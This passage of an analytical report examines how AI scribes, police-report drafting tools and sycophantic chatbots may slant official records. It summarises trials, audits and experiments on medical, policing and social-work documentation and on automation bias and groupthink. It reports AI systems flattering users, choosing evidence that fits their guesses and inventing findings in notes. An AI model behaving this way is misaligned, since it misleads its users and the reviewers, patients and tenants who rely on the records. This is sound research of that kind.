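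The interviewees were nevertheless enthusiastic about the tools. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, and some could finish work at a normal hour for the first time in years. At the same webinar, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, said that a pilot in his adult protection team had saved staff up to nine hours a week on average. He also said that records had become more detailed and accurate, and that staff no longer had to interrupt conversations to take notes. Morgan introduced the tool himself. The council trained 1,100 people to use it, and about 300 use it regularly. Its use is voluntary, so the people who dislike it or find it unreliable have presumably stopped.

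Morgan compares the scribe to a Dictaphone with a typist built in, and says that the council doesn't ask it to analyse anything. But he also says it produces a list of agreed actions from an hour's conversation between a social worker and a supervisor, which requires deciding which remarks amounted to an agreed action. A model that selects and summarises has much more room to favour the author's view than one that only transcribes. Some of the institute's interviewees used only the transcription and others also used the summaries, so two records that both count as "AI-assisted" may carry quite different risks.

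### Medicine

In Canada, Ontario's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, tested AI medical scribes before approving them for sale to health-care providers. It sent all bidders the same two recordings of simulated conversations between health professionals and patients, and medical professionals judged whether the resulting notes were accurate and complete. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviews their comments on the 20 vendors the agency later approved. All 20 had produced at least one kind of inaccuracy.

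| Fault in the notes | Systems with the fault, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented content | 9 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Key details about mental health missing in at least one of the two tests | 17 |
| Mental health problems, or key details about them, missing in both tests | 6 |

The invented content included referrals for therapy and blood tests that nobody in the recordings had mentioned. Some notes included "no masses found", although nobody in the recordings had discussed masses. This may be the most dangerous of these errors, because a later doctor could take it as an examination result and decide not to repeat the examination.

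The table counts systems rather than errors, so a system that made one mistake counts the same as one that made ten, and the table does not give an error rate. The vendors produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The auditor points out that the vendors could have run the recordings several times, in which case the systems might do worse in ordinary use than in the test. But the purchasing arrangement began in April 2025, and newer versions may well do better.

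Accuracy had little influence on which systems the agency approved. It accounted for 4% of the available marks, compared with 30% for the vendor's presence in Ontario, and a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still pass. Doctors received guidance to review the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. The auditor recommended requiring this confirmation. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian policy research group, the government has said it has acted on some of the audit's recommendations.

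Most of these errors have no obvious connection with a doctor's opinion. The doctor in the recording had prescribed a particular drug, so a note that names a different one contradicts the doctor's view as well as the facts. The missing mental health details are more interesting because seventeen systems from different vendors lost the same kind of information, which suggests a shared tendency rather than unrelated mistakes. If scribes did this in ordinary practice, a health authority that counted diagnoses from their notes would underestimate mental illness, whatever its doctors believed. Two recordings are too few to establish such a pattern, since these conversations may have mentioned mental health only briefly or indirectly.

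The test could not have detected sycophancy, because no recording had a second version in which the doctor voiced a different suspicion. The auditor criticised Supply Ontario for failing to test for bias, but was mainly concerned with unfair treatment of groups, such as when a scribe misunderstands a patient's accent. A scribe could pass a test for that kind of bias and still defer to doctors.

Evidence from England comes from real records but is less systematic. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) combines a poll of 4,039 adults with 44 accounts from people who chose to write in. Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients, began the work after patients complained that scribes were causing errors in their records. One contributor, who was also a health professional, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and reported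 it. The service eventually corrected the summary and called the mistake a typo. Several other patients also noticed errors their clinicians had missed. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a case from a later Healthwatch warning. A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no loss of the protective coating around the nerves, but the scribe dropped the word "null", so the record reported the damage that the test had ruled out.

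These stories show that wrong entries get past clinicians, and that patients sometimes act as the last check. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, since people with a complaint are more likely to write in. Patients can also notice a diagnosis they never received much more easily than a summary that gives their own explanation less space than the doctor's, so slanted records could be common without producing many such stories.

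Doctors who use AI scribes report both frequent errors and better notes. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* describes an August 2025 survey of 1,003 British general practitioners, 141 of whom were using a scribe. Of these users, 80% said they spent less time on documentation, and 55% rated the scribe's notes as better than standard ones. But 32% saw errors often or always, including 14% who reported errors with significant or critical implications. The doctors may be correcting the errors and keeping the fuller notes, or some may be judging notes by how complete and fluent they look. The survey can't separate these explanations because the doctors were rating their own records.

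Records that people write without a scribe also contain errors. In another survey for Healthwatch England, reported in Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*, a quarter of adults said they had spotted errors in their records, ranging from wrong personal details to missing diagnoses and medications. One contributor to the 2026 research found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch England concludes that nobody yet knows whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians. Parker similarly concedes that in social work, a scribe's output may be as good as a stretched professional's own notes, or better.

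### Policing

In 2024, Adams and colleagues ran a randomised trial of Draft One, an AI tool for drafting police reports, in the police department of Manchester, New Hampshire. They assigned 42 patrol officers to use the tool and 43 to write reports as usual, then measured the time between opening and submitting each of 755 reports. The tool made no significant difference to that time, either in the trial or in a further analysis of 6,084 reports over a full year.

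Axon's publicity quoted an officer who said that colleagues using the tool spent 82% less time on reports. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, calculated that reports took an average of eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without it, according to the broadcaster KQED. The Manchester trial should have detected savings that large, since reports there took about 55 minutes on average beforehand. It could have missed a small saving, because the researchers had planned it to detect a reduction of ten minutes. They also studied only one department and did not examine the reports' content.

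A later experiment used 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of them written with Draft One, to examine their quality. Adams et al. asked 92 supervisors from American police forces to rate them without knowing which ones involved AI. The supervisors had approved reports for nearly 22 years on average, and they produced 354 ratings between them. They could not tell the two kinds of report apart any better than by tossing a coin. They gave similar overall marks to both, but they rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer who worked on both studies, says in a summary that the ACLU quotes that the difference would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th on perceived accuracy. (The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, opposes the use of these tools.)

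The ratings measure how accurate the reports seemed to supervisors, not how many errors they contained when compared with the body-camera footage. The result also depends on only 20 AI-assisted reports, and accuracy was one of several qualities the supervisors rated, which makes it likelier that at least one would show a difference by chance. For accuracy alone, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was 3.8%. The AI-assisted reports did worse on every rating, but these are not independent confirmations, because a supervisor who dislikes a report will tend to mark it down on everything.

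The approval decisions bear more directly on institutional records. The supervisors approved about 22% of the reports in both groups, so they were strict, but no stricter with the reports they considered less accurate. They also rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, but this did not lower the approval rate either. Less complete reports are to be expected from a tool that works from audio and cannot describe anything that nobody said aloud.

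Drafting from audio could also slant reports without any sycophancy. The training for the Manchester trial taught officers to describe their actions and observations aloud and to record a spoken summary, because earlier tests had shown that this made the drafts more accurate and detailed. The transcript therefore contains a running commentary from one of the people involved. If an officer says "he's resisting" and the other man says nothing, the only account of the struggle in the model's input is the officer's. No study has measured how much this affects the finished reports. An officer writing alone would also have relied on their own account, but an AI draft may look to readers like a neutral product of the recording.

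A British pilot tested a different tool on witness statements, which are supposed to be in the witness's own words. Hertfordshire police used the tool after video interviews with victims of domestic abuse, and Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) studied its first version in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement and Report Generation*. The statements contained small omissions and errors, some of them hallucinations, and words that witnesses do not normally use. The tool helped officers who struggled with writing, but experienced officers produced better statements without it. Extra checking cancelled some of the time savings, and Adams cites a net increase of 18.5 minutes per incident from the same evaluation. The developers had already prepared a revised version when the evaluation came out.

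Under the Hertfordshire procedure, the officer and the witness must agree on the final text before the witness signs it. The housing authority has no such safeguard, and the tenant in the damp case never sees the report before it becomes the record. A distressed witness may still accept an officer's version of events, but requiring a signature puts the draft in front of someone who was there and may not share the author's assumption.

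Studies by developers of drafting tools are more favourable. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes a blind comparison of 113 pairs of reports, in which experts gave the assisted reports an average of 4.20 for terminology and the others 3.97. Axon's *Draft One: quality study overview* describes a blind comparison by 24 experts, in which reports written with the tool did better on terminology and coherence, and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity.

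The ratings for neutrality and objectivity are the closest this research comes to measuring slant. They are some evidence against it, since experts in criminal law and equity should have noticed if Draft One's reports regularly sounded biased towards the police. But a reader can only judge the neutrality of what is on the page, and the report on the damp flat would probably have scored well.

A better test would give Draft One the same audio twice, with a different type of crime entered each time, and compare the narratives with the footage. Researchers could do this with new recordings, but not with the reports that police departments have already filed. The digital rights group EFF found that Draft One does not save its first draft.

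## Why authors and reviewers may let a slanted draft through

The inspector and her team leader both approve the report on the damp flat, but neither is well placed to check it. The inspector has been in the flat and could notice that the report doesn't mention the gutter until the last line, but she has just finished a chat in which the assistant went along with her view that condensation is the cause. The team leader wasn't in the chat, so it hasn't made him more confident in that view, but he never saw the wall and has only the report. Experiments on people who talk to agreeable chatbots are therefore evidence about the inspector, while trials in which professionals receive wrong advice from a machine apply mainly to the team leader.

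### What agreement does to the author

Even without an assistant, authors are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that favour what they already believe. Batista and Griffiths attribute much of it to positive testing, the habit of testing an idea by looking for cases that would fit it. Someone worried about coffee searches for "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects", gets a page of risks, and doesn't notice that the results reflect the wording of the search. Similarly, an inspector who suspects condensation looks for wet washing. The habit is often sensible, and close to the best method when the thing sought is rare, but it misleads when the guess determines which evidence comes back.

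In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with people and then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. The paper's best-known finding is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Counts in the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), show that this figure is a difference in percentage points. On requests for personal advice, human replies endorsed the asker's action in 39.1% of cases and the models did so in 77.2% to 94.3%, or about 87% on average. The models therefore endorsed users more than twice as often as people did, a gap of about 48 points. A relative increase of 49% would have put the models at only about 58%. The Decoder, a technology news site, also reads the chart in *Science* as showing percentage points.

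These rates cover only the replies that plainly endorsed or rejected what the user had done. Cheng and colleagues set aside the rest, 57% to 86% of replies depending on the model, because their human checkers could not reliably tell implied approval from neutrality. When they counted explicit endorsements as a share of all replies, nine of the eleven models still endorsed users more often than people did.

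In one of the experiments, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable in one group and unreasonable in the other. Afterwards, people in the first group rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In the experiments with imagined quarrels, participants also wrote a letter to the other person. Half of those who had read an agreeable reply apologised or admitted fault in the letter, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one. These letters are the closest thing in the study to a filed document, and the chatbot's opinion evidently affected what people wrote.

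People did not seem to notice when a chatbot was just agreeing with them. About 7% of participants who talked to the agreeable chatbot remarked, without prompting, that it was objective or unbiased, as did 8% of those who talked to the critical one. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but the reply influenced them just as much. An author who mistakes agreement for a neutral assessment has little reason to reread the draft.

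The experiments had no group that received neutral advice or no advice, so part of the difference may come from the critical chatbot, which made people doubt themselves. A quarrel with a sister also usually involves a person's self-image more than the cause of a damp patch does, although an inspector who has blamed tenants for years may have past judgments to defend.

### Evidence chosen to fit a guess

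Batista and Griffiths had players look for the rule behind 2-4-6, a number game that puts no one's self-image at stake. In each of three rounds, players rated their confidence in their guess from 0 to 100. The chatbot had five versions, all built on GPT-5.1.

| How the chatbot behaved | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed even numbers from a fixed random list | 29.5% |
| Picked examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
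| Praised the person's thinking, with no instruction about examples | 11.8% |
| Picked examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the game with no instruction about examples or praise | 5.9% |

The last row is the most relevant to an office, because nobody had told that chatbot to agree with anyone. Its users did about as badly as those whose examples the researchers had deliberately tailored, and they also became slightly more confident, by 5.4 points on average, compared with 9.5 in the tailored group. People who saw the random list lost 56.8 points of confidence and found the rule most often. The difference between the tailored and contradicting versions could be chance, but the gap between the ordinary chatbot and the random list is much too large for that. (More people in the random group left before giving a final rating, so the exact size of the drop in confidence is less certain.)

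Batista and Griffiths explain the result with Bayes' rule, which describes how a rational person should learn. After seeing a piece of evidence *d*, belief in a hypothesis *h* should be proportional to the earlier belief multiplied by how likely *h* made that evidence:

*p*(*h* | *d*) ∝ *p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*)

A sound rule for learning from evidence leads towards the truth, given enough evidence from the world. But an agreeable assistant draws its evidence from the user's guess, *h*\*, so the user applies the rule to examples that the guess produced.

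Suppose, in a simplified housing case, that an inspector thinks condensation and a building fault are equally likely causes. In condensation cases, 80% of the details one could mention point to living habits; in building-fault cases, only 20% do. Each detail that points to habits should therefore multiply the odds of condensation by four. If the flat has a building fault and an assistant picks three details at random, at least two will usually point to the building, and the inspector will move towards the truth. If the assistant picks details as though condensation were the cause, most will point to habits whatever the actual cause. Three details that point to habits raise the inspector's odds of condensation from even to 64 to 1.

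A colleague who had guessed a building fault would become just as sure of the fault. If equal numbers of inspectors start with each guess, their average belief in condensation stays at 50%. Batista and Griffiths prove the general result that the group gets no closer to the truth on average, while each member becomes more certain.

Unlike the players, who saw only what the chatbot showed them, the inspector wrote the notes and may remember the gutter. This advantage is probably greatest on the day of the visit and smaller if she signs a batch of reports a week later.

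### An agreeable chatbot that brought people together

Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the Carnegie Mellon paper that TechTarget's article cited as contrary evidence, found the opposite of what most researchers expected. They had 1,510 American adults each complete ten of 30 tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing money between a savings account and a share fund, and deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each task, the researchers then randomly assigned them to decide alone, chat with an ordinary chatbot, or chat with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The suggested opening message stated the participant's leaning, much as the inspector had stated hers.

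The researchers measured sycophancy by listing 201 arguments for and against the choices and having another language model record which ones came up in each conversation. They then compared the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. In the control group, these choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely people's choices vary).

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
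|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of raising an argument if it favoured the user's leaning | 29 points | 59 points |
| Share of arguments that favoured the leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the distance between the two sides, in standard deviations | −0.22 | −0.03 (no clear effect) |

The ordinary chatbot was plainly sycophantic, yet it closed about a fifth of the gap between the two sides. The effect was statistically clear in ten of the 30 tasks, and only one task, about the price people would pay for coffee, showed some sign of the opposite. Of the 249 experts the researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further apart, and only 10% expected it to bring them together by as much as it did.

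Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot brought people closer together because it also raised arguments against their leaning. About 38% of its arguments did so, and people are most likely to have overlooked these, so each one may have had more influence. In tasks with a correct answer, people who had chatted also made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller, so the chat seems to have informed them. The researchers also considered whether people had noticed the flattery and reacted against it. If so, the more sycophantic chatbot should have brought them even closer together, but its effect was close to zero.

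This is consistent with the number game, even though more than a third of the arguments here conflicted with the person's view and the tailored examples in the game never conflicted with the player's guess. Both studies suggest that what an assistant leaves out matters more than how pleasant it is. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery or open agreement did. In the number game, the chatbot that praised people did no worse than the one that ran the game without instructions.

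The more sycophantic chatbot did, however, make people more certain of their choices than the ordinary one did, while improving their accuracy by less, though the difference in accuracy was not always statistically clear. An inspector who feels certain is less likely to reread the draft. The conversations lasted only two and a half to four minutes, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm on questions that touch people's identity or ego. But they found that most of 54 other models were less sycophantic than their ordinary chatbot, so an unusually mild model cannot explain their result.

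### From the chat to the file

Whether this carries over to records can only be inferred, because the experiment ended with a decision and nobody filed a document. The person who read the counterarguments also made the decision. In the housing authority, the inspector may discuss the case with the assistant, but the board decides on the budget and sees only what reached the record. The assistant could mention the gutter during the discussion and leave it out of the write-up. The inspector would then have heard the counterargument, but every later reader would be like the people who saw only tailored examples.

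Okumura's experiments offer some support for this, since they showed how readily models drop causal caution in practical writing. Among the practical requests, 200 asked for a concrete recommendation or for reasons to support one, and only one of the responses kept the caution that the data required. The experiments did not compare a discussion with a later write-up by the same assistant, so they show only that models tend to leave qualifications out of the kinds of documents offices ask for.

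In the example, the inspector asked for the usual write-up without discussing the case, so she received a finished account, whereas the participants had received a set of considerations. She also knows much more about damp than most of them knew about their tasks. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the chat moved people more when they had misunderstood the task at first, although this difference could be due to chance. If the benefit comes from hearing something new, an experienced author may benefit less. But an inspector who did discuss the case might change her mind and file a better report than she would have written alone.

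Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied a task closer to office writing. They asked 198 people to draft two emails, one of them a complaint to a property manager about a noisy neighbour, and to revise them with feedback from an AI. The researchers used four versions of the same model: an ordinary one, an "objective" one that put accuracy before agreement, and two instructed to be agreeable. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions. But people wrote every word themselves, and the researchers graded the emails on writing quality, so a well-written email that treated the neighbour unfairly could have scored highly.

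In a second experiment, 200 people discussed policy questions with the same four versions. Which version they used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions, but those who used the objective one were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions. In both experiments, participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They did not rate the two agreeable versions above the ordinary one, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's study, participants slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot to the more sycophantic one. People seem not to want more agreement than ordinary models give, but to dislike getting less. Authors are therefore unlikely to ask for an assistant that would challenge their drafts.

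### How a reviewer comes to rely on a draft

The team leader's difficulty resembles automation bias, which researchers first studied in aircraft cockpits and control rooms. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it leaves out. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that search software for security flaws, divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The team leader makes an error of commission by approving "condensation, occupant behaviour" as the cause, and an error of omission by not asking whether anyone has looked at the gutter.

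The standard account is a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and the military. As Okumura summarises it, the review distinguishes complacency, a general reliance on automated advice, from bias, which is adopting that advice without checking it independently. It attributes both to how people divide their limited attention, and finds that they skip checks most readily when they have a lot to think about. On this view, the team leader need not be lazy or gullible to let a slanted draft through. He has a pile of reports, and past ones have mostly been fine, so he spends his time on those with visible gaps. Okumura adds that language models produce fluent explanations, which make advice seem more credible.

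Automation bias seems to vary with the task, the design of the software and how far people are accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The author's signature may also make the reviewer less careful. If he thinks the report is the inspector's own work, he may rely on her visit to the flat, even though the assistant chose the order and emphasis. Bad advice can also mislead people when they believe a person wrote it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice made readers less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI advice, though people had written all of it. A slanted report like the one about Ms J's home might get past a reviewer just as easily if a colleague had written it without an assistant.

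### Trials with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of whether training protects people from wrong AI suggestions. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious clinical errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT.

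According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, physicians who could consult error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. Those with flawed advice scored 14 points lower, and their accuracy on the most likely diagnosis was 18.3 points lower. The newsletter attributes the gap to AI exposure, but both groups could consult the AI, so the 14 points compare correct advice with flawed advice. Correct advice presumably raised the first group's score, so physicians working alone might have scored somewhere between the two groups.

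In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from the medical sources it cited. They judged whether the sources supported the model's answer, and could then change their own. The model's errors were its own mistakes, not ones the researchers had planted. On average, the assistance clearly helped. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

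The harm was concentrated in cases where the model was wrong but at least one of its citations seemed to support it. In 48 cases the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers that looked well supported may have belonged to harder questions. Trusting a supported answer was also reasonable, because the model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians who rated its citations found support for its answer.

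This result matters for slant because a slanted draft usually cites real evidence. A team leader who checked the inspector's notes for the clothes horse and the mould would find both, and might then accept the draft's conclusion. The same check would expose an invented humidity reading. The physicians were not reading slanted reports, so applying the result to slanted drafts is an inference, but the result suggests that accurate details can make a draft's wrong conclusion harder to reject.

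A study of consistently biased advice is more relevant to slanted drafts than a study of advice with scattered errors. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with recommendations from an AI that was systematically wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on using language models for second medical opinions, reports that the clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate and that visual explanations of the AI's output did not remove the effect.

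The largest effects come from an older trial with an image-reading system. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 40 mammograms, 12 of which carried a deliberately wrong suggestion from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings dropped from 79.7% to 19.8%. The very experienced readers' share dropped less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

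### Reviewers who do catch errors

Other professionals have resisted wrong advice much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without an AI system that reads images. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 of those, or one in ten, met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting its error. Some pathologists would have been wrong in some of those 120 observations without the system, so the share of correct opinions that they abandoned is probably higher than a tenth. Overall, the pathologists were still clearly more accurate with the system than without it.

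*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined 560 assessments in which experts first estimated the proportion of tumour cells in a tissue sample and then saw an AI's estimate. The experts gave up a correct judgment for a wrong one in 38 cases, or about 7%. That share counts assessments where the AI was right, so the rate when the AI was wrong was higher. The experts also corrected 29 of their own mistakes. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgments more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. This only partly fits the attention account, which would lead us to expect more frequent errors as well.

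Professionals can also pass over good advice from an AI. *AI Consilium* summarises a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. The physicians must have passed over a good deal of correct advice. So the evidence does not show that reviewers approve whatever a machine produces, and an organisation might reasonably worry about staff who ignore good drafts as well as staff who accept bad ones.

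In both pathology studies, the experts could look at the tissue, so they had independent evidence to compare with the AI's opinion. In one study they had already committed to an estimate, a safeguard that organisations can adopt. The team leader has neither independent evidence nor a prior estimate. He is more like the American police supervisors, who had only the text, rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate and still approved them as often as the others. If the inspector's photographs and notes came with the report, the pathologists would be a fairer comparison.

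### Why a shared assumption is hard to notice

A reviewer cannot check everything with equal care, so he looks harder at what surprises him. This catches random mistakes reasonably well, because some of them will contradict what he expects, but it is bad at catching a slant that matches the office's usual opinion, because the draft reads as another ordinary case. Confirmation bias and automation bias both make him more likely to approve it.

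In the earlier housing authority example, there were reports on 2,000 homes, living habits were the true cause of damp in 800 of them, and 200 reports named the wrong cause. Suppose the team leader believes most damp is condensation and reopens every report that blames the building. If the mistakes are random, 1,160 reports blame the building and 80 of them are wrong, so he corrects 80 of the 200 mistakes. If all the mistakes blame living habits when the building is at fault, 1,000 reports blame the building and all of them are right. He then finds nothing to correct, which will probably strengthen his faith in the process.

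None of the trials with doctors compared wrong advice that matched the readers' expectations with wrong advice that contradicted them, so the size of this effect in real reviews is unknown. The effect also depends on what the reviewer believes. A team leader who had spent ten years repairing gutters might instead reopen the 1,000 reports that blame tenants, which include all 200 mistakes.

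## Groupthink and agreement that only looks independent

Individual slants add up to a wrong picture of the housing stock only if they lean the same way across the organisation. Staff often agree, but when every inspector names condensation, their reports don't show why. The inspectors may have reached the same conclusion from separate evidence, or they may have copied each other, kept their doubts to themselves, or started from the same assumption. Social scientists were studying these possibilities long before people used language models to draft reports.

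### How groups come to agree

The psychologist Irving Janis described groupthink in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), a study of American foreign policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. In groupthink, members of a close-knit group drift towards agreement and stop testing alternatives because they care more about unanimity. Janis thought this was more likely when the group is cut off from outside opinion, has a leader who makes his preference known, lacks a set procedure for weighing options, and is under stress. He listed eight symptoms. Members believe that the group can't fail and is morally right, explain away warnings, and stereotype their opponents. They also censor themselves, treat silence as agreement, put pressure on dissenters, and sometimes act as "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the rest.

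The evidence for the full model is weak. Janis chose cases whose outcomes he already knew, and few later experiments have tested all his conditions together. Experiments give some support to the idea that a directive leader narrows discussion, but results on cohesion, which Janis considered the main condition, are mixed. Sally Fuller and Ramon Aldag argued that the model is too deterministic and that its popularity has narrowed research on group decisions. The model also describes people who deliberate together. The authority's board does that, but its inspectors visit flats alone and write alone, so their agreement probably needs another explanation.

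Agreement that only looks independent may come from an information cascade, which Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described in 1992. Suppose inspectors visit the same block in turn to find the cause of a problem. Each sees one sign, which points to the right cause 70% of the time, and can read the causes that earlier inspectors entered but not what they saw. If the first two inspectors enter condensation and the third sees a sign of a building fault, her sign cancels one of theirs, and the other still favours condensation by 7 to 3. She reasonably enters condensation. So does everyone after her, whatever they see, and their entries add no information. If inspectors follow their own sign whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, about 16% of such sequences settle on the wrong cause. If a hundred inspectors each recorded only what they saw, the majority would almost never be wrong. A cascade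 can form without anyone feeling pressure to conform, and one strong public finding, such as a surveyor's report, can end it.

Groups can also fail to use facts that their members have. In a 1985 experiment, Stasser and Titus asked groups of students to choose a candidate for student-body president. In some groups, the researchers divided the facts so that the best candidate looked weaker to each member than to someone with all the facts. These groups could have found the best candidate by pooling what they knew, but they mostly discussed what everybody already knew and usually chose someone else. In the housing authority, the inspector might know about the gutter, the repairs desk might know about an old leak, and the tenant might know when the mould appeared.

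Staff may also agree because they are rewarded for it. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models a firm that can't directly observe how hard a worker has looked into a question, so it compares the worker's report with the manager's own opinion. Paying for a match encourages effort, but it also encourages the worker to guess what the manager thinks and shade the report towards it, which makes the report less informative. The firm may do better to drop this incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. A team leader who sends back every report that blames the building creates a similar incentive without paying anyone.

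### The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment. The estimate, which involved no AI, concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles of biological weapons, no substantial stockpiles of chemical ones, and no attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme, according to *Case Study: Iraq*, a chapter of a presidential commission's 2005 report.

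The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found that most major judgments in the 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programs overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it. One cause was "layering", in which analysts built assessments on earlier assessments without carrying their uncertainty forward. Analysts treated a certain tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. They inferred, largely from the truck, that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. They then inferred, largely from those movements, that Iraq had resumed production and held up to 500 tonnes of chemical agent, much of it added in the past year. If each of three such inferences had a 70% chance of being right, given the one before it,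 all three would have only a 34% chance of being right. The estimate did not state how much these conclusions depended on the truck. A postwar reassessment found that the movements were probably ordinary maintenance and supply.

The agencies had also more than doubled their satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002. The analysts didn't know the extent of this change, and *Case Study* concludes that much of the "increased" activity they reported may only have reflected the larger number of photographs. A housing authority that sent more inspectors to one estate could similarly mistake extra reports of damp for an increase in damp.

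The Senate committee attributed the failure partly to "group think", citing Janis, and found several of his symptoms, including selective gathering of information and collective rationalisation. Analysts tended to assume that sources who denied there were weapons programmes were lying or ill-informed. But hundreds of people in separate agencies are not the small, close-knit group that Janis described, and the other accounts explain some of the details better. The officials in charge had less than three weeks, so they began by taking language from existing papers, much as people in a cascade rely on earlier entries. The CIA kept doubts about two main sources on mobile biological laboratories in cables that most outside specialists never saw, which is a case of unshared facts. An independent rocket expert felt that CIA analysts had come to him for a particular answer. This resembles the pressure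 in Prendergast's model, although neither inquiry found evidence that political pressure had shaped the assessments.

The agencies had formal procedures for challenging assumptions, such as devil's advocates, but did not use them. They also skipped the usual review by outside experts. A senior official told the committee that they would only have been "an amen chorus", since nobody held a different view. Yet the State Department's intelligence bureau, the Department of Energy and the Air Force had all dissented on particular points, and *Case Study* judges their positions at least somewhat closer to the truth. It faults analysts for letting a reasonable hypothesis harden into a presumption, not for suspecting Iraq, which had hidden weapons programmes before.

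### What an assistant changes

An assistant can preserve the differences between authors or remove them. If it repeats each author's opinion, an office with mixed opinions will produce mixed reports. Suppose it changes the named cause in 100 reports a year, always to the one the author favoured, and a share *s* of those authors favour condensation. The authority's total for condensation then changes by

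100 × (2*s* − 1)

If opinion is evenly split, the total does not change. If 60% of the authors favour condensation, the total rises by 20, and if 90% do, it rises by 80. The common direction comes from an opinion the staff already share, which sycophancy turns into entries in the database.

That share will probably be high where inspectors have had the same training, answer to the same team leader, or fill in a form that lists washing and windows before gutters. It will be lower where some came from roofing and others from heating, and where they write down their own view before reading anyone else's.

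Other influences are the same in every chat, whatever the author thinks. The authority may have written standing instructions that describe condensation as the usual cause, or given the assistant earlier reports on the block. The model may also lean towards condensation when nobody has expressed an opinion. These influences push the roofer's report in the same direction as everyone else's. Deferring to him would at least preserve his disagreement, but an assistant that ignored its users' opinions would repeat its own bias in every report. Reducing sycophancy could therefore make an organisation's records more uniform, which is an improvement only if the model is right more often than the staff.

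An assistant can also narrow differences between the people who consult it, as the ordinary chatbot did in the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann. The narrowing was greater among people who used AI tools at least once a week. Some of the narrowing probably came from learning, but an organisation whose staff have all consulted the same assistant can't treat their later agreement as independent.

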